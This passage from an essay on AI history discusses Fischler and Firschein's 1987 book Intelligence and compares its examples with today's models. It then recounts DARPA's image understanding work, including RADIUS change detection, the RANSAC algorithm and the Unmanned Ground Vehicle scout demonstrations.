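Some of the papers they chose get around this by looking for the best interpretation of the whole image at once. One, by Stuart and Donald Geman, describes a way to clean up a noisy picture by making many small random changes. The method favors changes that make neighboring points agree with each other and with the original picture. At first it also accepts many changes that make the result worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor answer, but it gradually accepts fewer of them. Fischler's face-finding program at Lockheed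 had also looked for the arrangement with the best overall fit.

### An open collection of abilities

Fischler and Firschein (1987) wrote *Intelligence* for the sort of person who reads *Scientific American*, though they also hoped to tell their colleagues something new. They declined to define intelligence precisely and described it as "an open collection of attributes", including learning, planning, using language, making sense of contradictory information and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. They treated consciousness and emotion as related but separate.

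A list like this lets researchers study one ability at a time, but it doesn't settle how many of these abilities a machine needs to count as intelligent. Fischler and Firschein were also wary of judging intelligence by performance alone, and described a coin-matching program to show why. On each turn, the computer and a person choose heads or tails. The person scores a point if the choices match, and the computer scores if they differ.

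The program counts what its opponent has done after each of the 16 possible sequences of four moves. Suppose the opponent has just played heads, heads, tails, heads, and has previously followed that sequence with tails nine times and heads three times. The program predicts tails, so it chooses heads. It beats almost everyone who doesn't know how it works, because people are bad at choosing randomly. The rules forbid the opponent from flipping a coin, which would take away the program's advantage.

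The program learns from experience and predicts its opponent well, so it seems to have two of the main attributes of intelligence. But the programmer supplied the idea that the last four moves matter, and the program only counts. Fischler and Firschein admitted that someone could say much the same about people, who may be born with most of the models they need and only adjust them. This seriously weakens the example, because if simple machinery rules out intelligence, it might rule it out in people too.

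The unifying theme of *Intelligence* is representation, the form in which a person or program stores knowledge. The first chapter illustrates it with a puzzle. Seventeen sticks form a two-by-three grid of squares, and the solver has to find every way to remove five sticks so that exactly three squares remain, with no sticks left over. A program that represents the puzzle as sticks has about 6,000 combinations to test, while one that represents it as squares has only the 20 ways of choosing which three to keep.

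The solver can narrow the search further by using the fact that twelve sticks remain and three separate squares need four each, so no two squares can share a side. Only two arrangements meet that condition, and both are solutions. The search is now about 3,000 times smaller, but a person, not the program, noticed the useful fact. Fischler and Firschein thought a crucial difficulty was that a program had no good way to choose the best representation for itself or to tell which of its stored facts were relevant.

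### The limits of machines in 1987

Computers could already solve high school algebra problems, answer questions about a simple story and do the geometric analogies used in IQ tests. But someone had to prepare the program specially for each kind of task, rather than just describe the task to it in conversation.

Vision posed a worse problem for computers. Fischler and Firschein distinguished sequential problems, which a solver can break into simple steps, from "gestalt" problems, which require looking at everything together. A reader can experience the difference by sliding a card with a small hole over a word in an unusual typeface. All the information passes through the hole, but the word is very hard to read. They thought that ordinary computers, which did one thing after another, suited only sequential problems. They also linked the two kinds of problem to the left and right halves of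 the brain. Later research suggests that this division is much less tidy, but their point about computers doesn't depend on it.

Fischler and Firschein were more cautious than some people writing about AI at the time. In spring 1987 they published a two-part article on the same questions in Computers and People. In the issue with the first part, the magazine's editor, Edmund Berkeley, noted that computers already played chess better than 95 percent of chess club members and argued that programming wisdom was a sensible goal too. Fischler and Firschein thought chess suited computers unusually well because it has limited positions and moves and rewards fast search.

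Fischler and Firschein ended their first chapter with a question meant to show how far machines had to go. If a man of 20 can pick ten pounds of blackberries in a day and a woman of 18 can pick nine, how many pounds will they pick when they go into the woods together? The sum is 19, but the joke is that the two may not spend the day picking. Fischler and Firschein asked how much information a machine would have to store to answer random questions like this.

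AI models in 2026 can give the sum and explain the joke. This is weak evidence, because they may have seen the question in training. *Fischler and Firschein's "Intelligence"* (Fisher, 2007) offers a scan of the whole book online with the publisher's permission. But current models also answer new questions that depend on everyday knowledge, and people regularly give them new tasks in ordinary language. AI did need special preparation in 1987, but that need has mostly gone.

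The book also contains a stricter test, free conversation with a discerning person. Fischler and Firschein thought this was the best measurable sign of intelligence, although a machine could fail it and still be intelligent. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with another person and an AI model, then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Five minutes is short, and the persona made a large difference, but no program of the 1980s came close. Current models do worse on another item in the book's list, knowing the limits of their own knowledge, because they still sometimes state false things confidently.

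In *The Vision Problem*, Fischler, Firschein and colleagues (1989) compared two approaches. "Signals to symbols" works in stages, from points of light to edges, surfaces and then named objects, and a mistake at an early stage can spoil everything after it. The alternative, which they called "monolithic computing", resembles the Gemans' method in looking for an answer that fits all the evidence together. They argued that parallel computers, which do many calculations at the same time, had made this approach feasible, and saw it as a possible way past the limits of sequential computers.

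Fischler and Firschein were right that parallel hardware would matter. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet object recognition contest by a huge margin. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, attribute the wider success of such networks to parallel graphics chips, better training methods and much larger data sets. The networks also learned their own representations from examples, which in the contest were 1.2 million labeled images. Devising representations had been a large part of the problem that Fischler and Firschein found so difficult.

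### Running a program at DARPA

In the preface to *Intelligence*, the authors thanked the DARPA officials who had overseen their work on machine vision. In the mid-1990s Firschein himself managed DARPA's image understanding program. Thomas Strat, who had also worked at SRI, later ran it.

A DARPA program manager decides what problem to pay researchers to solve and how to tell whether they have solved it. Alspector and Dietterich give the example of a 1971 speech program. DARPA worked with researchers to set the goal of a system that, within five years, could handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 percent errors of meaning. DARPA left the method open, and one team at Carnegie Mellon built a system in which many specialized components cooperated. Another team there used a statistical model of speech, and models derived from it were still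 in use decades later.

The manager also has much personal discretion. Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, recalls in the same article that a manager funded her work on probability although most of his program used logic. Her methods did well, and DARPA built them into its next program. A manager with poor judgment could presumably use the same discretion to deny a good idea funding.

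The image understanding program began long before Firschein worked there. Its researchers met at regular workshops, and VisionBib's *Journals starting with darp* lists about ten papers for 1977, the earliest year it covers, and more than seventy for 1987. Many are about tasks with obvious military uses, such as finding roads and runways in aerial photographs, making maps from pairs of images and picking out targets in infrared pictures. Others are about basic questions, such as how to recover the shape of a surface from its shading.

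Firschein (1995), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, presented the program to readers of an AI magazine. Setting a target for image understanding was harder than for speech, because there was no agreed measure of how well software "understands" an image. Two of the projects from this period avoided the problem by giving researchers a specific task. One was to help intelligence analysts notice changes in aerial images, and the other was to let an unmanned vehicle keep watch. In 1997 Firschein and Strat edited a volume on each project, *RADIUS* and *Reconnaissance, Surveillance, and Target Acquisition for the Unmanned Ground Vehicle*.

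### RADIUS

An imagery analyst may look at the same airfield or factory hundreds of times to see whether anything has changed. The obvious way to automate this, subtracting the old picture from the new one and marking what differs, works badly because most of the differences don't matter.

A program that compares two overhead pictures point by point reports large changes at an unchanged building when the camera angle or the sun's height differs. If the camera looks down at 30 degrees from the vertical, the roof of a 20-meter building appears about 11.5 meters to one side of its base. From the same angle on the opposite side, the roof appears 11.5 meters the other way, a shift of 23 meters between the pictures. The building's shadow is 11.5 meters long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and almost 35 meters long when it is at 30 degrees.

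RADIUS, short for Research and Development for Image Understanding Systems, was a joint project of DARPA and the CIA. It used a three-dimensional model of each site to account for such effects. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Using several images taken from different directions, an analyst builds a model of the site's buildings, roads and other fixed features. Software can help by finding the edges of roofs and calculating their heights.
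2. When a new image arrives, the software works out where the camera was and which way it pointed.
3. It then calculates where each part of the model should appear in the new image, and can draw the outlines on top.
4. It checks the places the analyst cares about. For example, it might look for a missing edge on a building or count the vehicles in a parking area.
5. The analyst looks at anything it reports, decides whether the change is real and updates the model if necessary.

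The second step depends on matching points in the image to known points on the ground, and some of the matches will be wrong. Averaging over all of them doesn't help much, since one bad match can shift the result a long way. Fischler and Robert Bolles had published a solution in 1980, called random sample consensus, or RANSAC, which first appeared at one of the program's workshops. RANSAC picks three matches at random, calculates the camera position they imply and counts how many of the other matches agree with it. After many tries, it keeps the position that the most matches agree with.

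If a fraction w of the matches are correct, the chance of picking at least one fully correct set of three in k tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − w³)ᵏ

If half the matches are wrong, a random set of three is fully correct only one time in eight. After 35 tries, though, the chance that at least one set was fully correct is better than 99 percent. The method can therefore handle a lot of bad data without identifying it in advance.

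Finding real changes was harder than placing the model on the image, partly because real changes are rare. In a hypothetical example, the software checks 10,000 buildings in a day, and 10 of them have changed. If it detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly reports a change at 1 percent of the others, it produces about 100 false reports, so only 9 of about 109 reports are real. An analyst who checks every report still looks at far fewer buildings than before, but may begin to ignore the reports because most are false.

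Working analysts tried RADIUS on a testbed, and university groups used its shared software to develop their own methods. RADIUS helped most with bookkeeping, such as keeping track of a site in three dimensions and showing the analyst the right spot in each new image. Analysts still had to interpret what was there. Developing software to recognize objects for military analysts became a large effort only after neural networks had improved, notably with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video.

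RANSAC spread much further, and programs still use it to join photographs into panoramas and to help robots work out where they are. Another workshop paper, from 1981, described how to line up two images by repeated small corrections, and this method became a standard way to follow points through a video. Both papers came from the image understanding program years before Firschein managed it.

### A vehicle that could keep watch

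The Unmanned Ground Vehicle project aimed to produce military scout vehicles that could drive themselves for part of a mission and report what they detected. An autonomous vehicle that DARPA funded in the 1980s had fallen short of its goals. The new project used converted Humvees in a series of demonstrations that ended at Fort Hood, Texas, in 1996. The demonstrations progressed from one vehicle to several working together, with a few people supervising.

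In Colorado State University's *Research Background*, Bruce Draper, a vision researcher who worked on the project from 1993 to 1996, compares the vehicles to today's self-driving cars. The comparison fits the driving better than the surveillance, because a self-driving car mostly has to notice things near the road, while a scout has to find a vehicle that may be two kilometers away, partly hidden and painted to match the landscape.

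At that distance, the camera can cover a wide area or show fine detail, but not both at once. Suppose it produces images 640 points wide and the target is 6 meters long. With a view 10 degrees wide, the target covers about 11 points, perhaps enough to notice something but hardly enough to identify it. With a 2-degree view, the target covers about 55 points, but the camera needs 45 images to sweep a quarter circle instead of 9. A sensible system searches with the wide view and zooms in on anything suspicious.

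The first clue to a target may be a warm engine in an infrared image, or paint in a color image that doesn't quite match the vegetation. While the scout is parked, software can look for movement by comparing successive images. Once the scout moves, everything in the picture moves too, so the software first has to estimate and remove that motion. A laser can measure the distance to a possible target, which lets the software work out its real size and rule out many mistakes.

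The vehicle then has to send its findings to someone. A black-and-white image of 640 by 480 points, at 8 bits each, contains about 2.5 million bits. Sending it uncompressed at 16,000 bits a second, a plausible rate for an army radio of the time, takes more than two and a half minutes. A cutout of 64 by 64 points takes about two seconds. A program that often mistakes rocks for tanks can therefore still be useful, since it can send a few small pictures and leave the decision to a person.

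The demonstrations did not lead directly to autonomous scouts in regular army use. The ground robots that American soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan in the following decade, mainly to inspect and disarm bombs, were mostly remote-controlled. Autonomous driving advanced faster than military ground surveillance. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a desert course of more than 130 miles in a DARPA competition, and several of the engineers who took part later started Google's self-driving car project.
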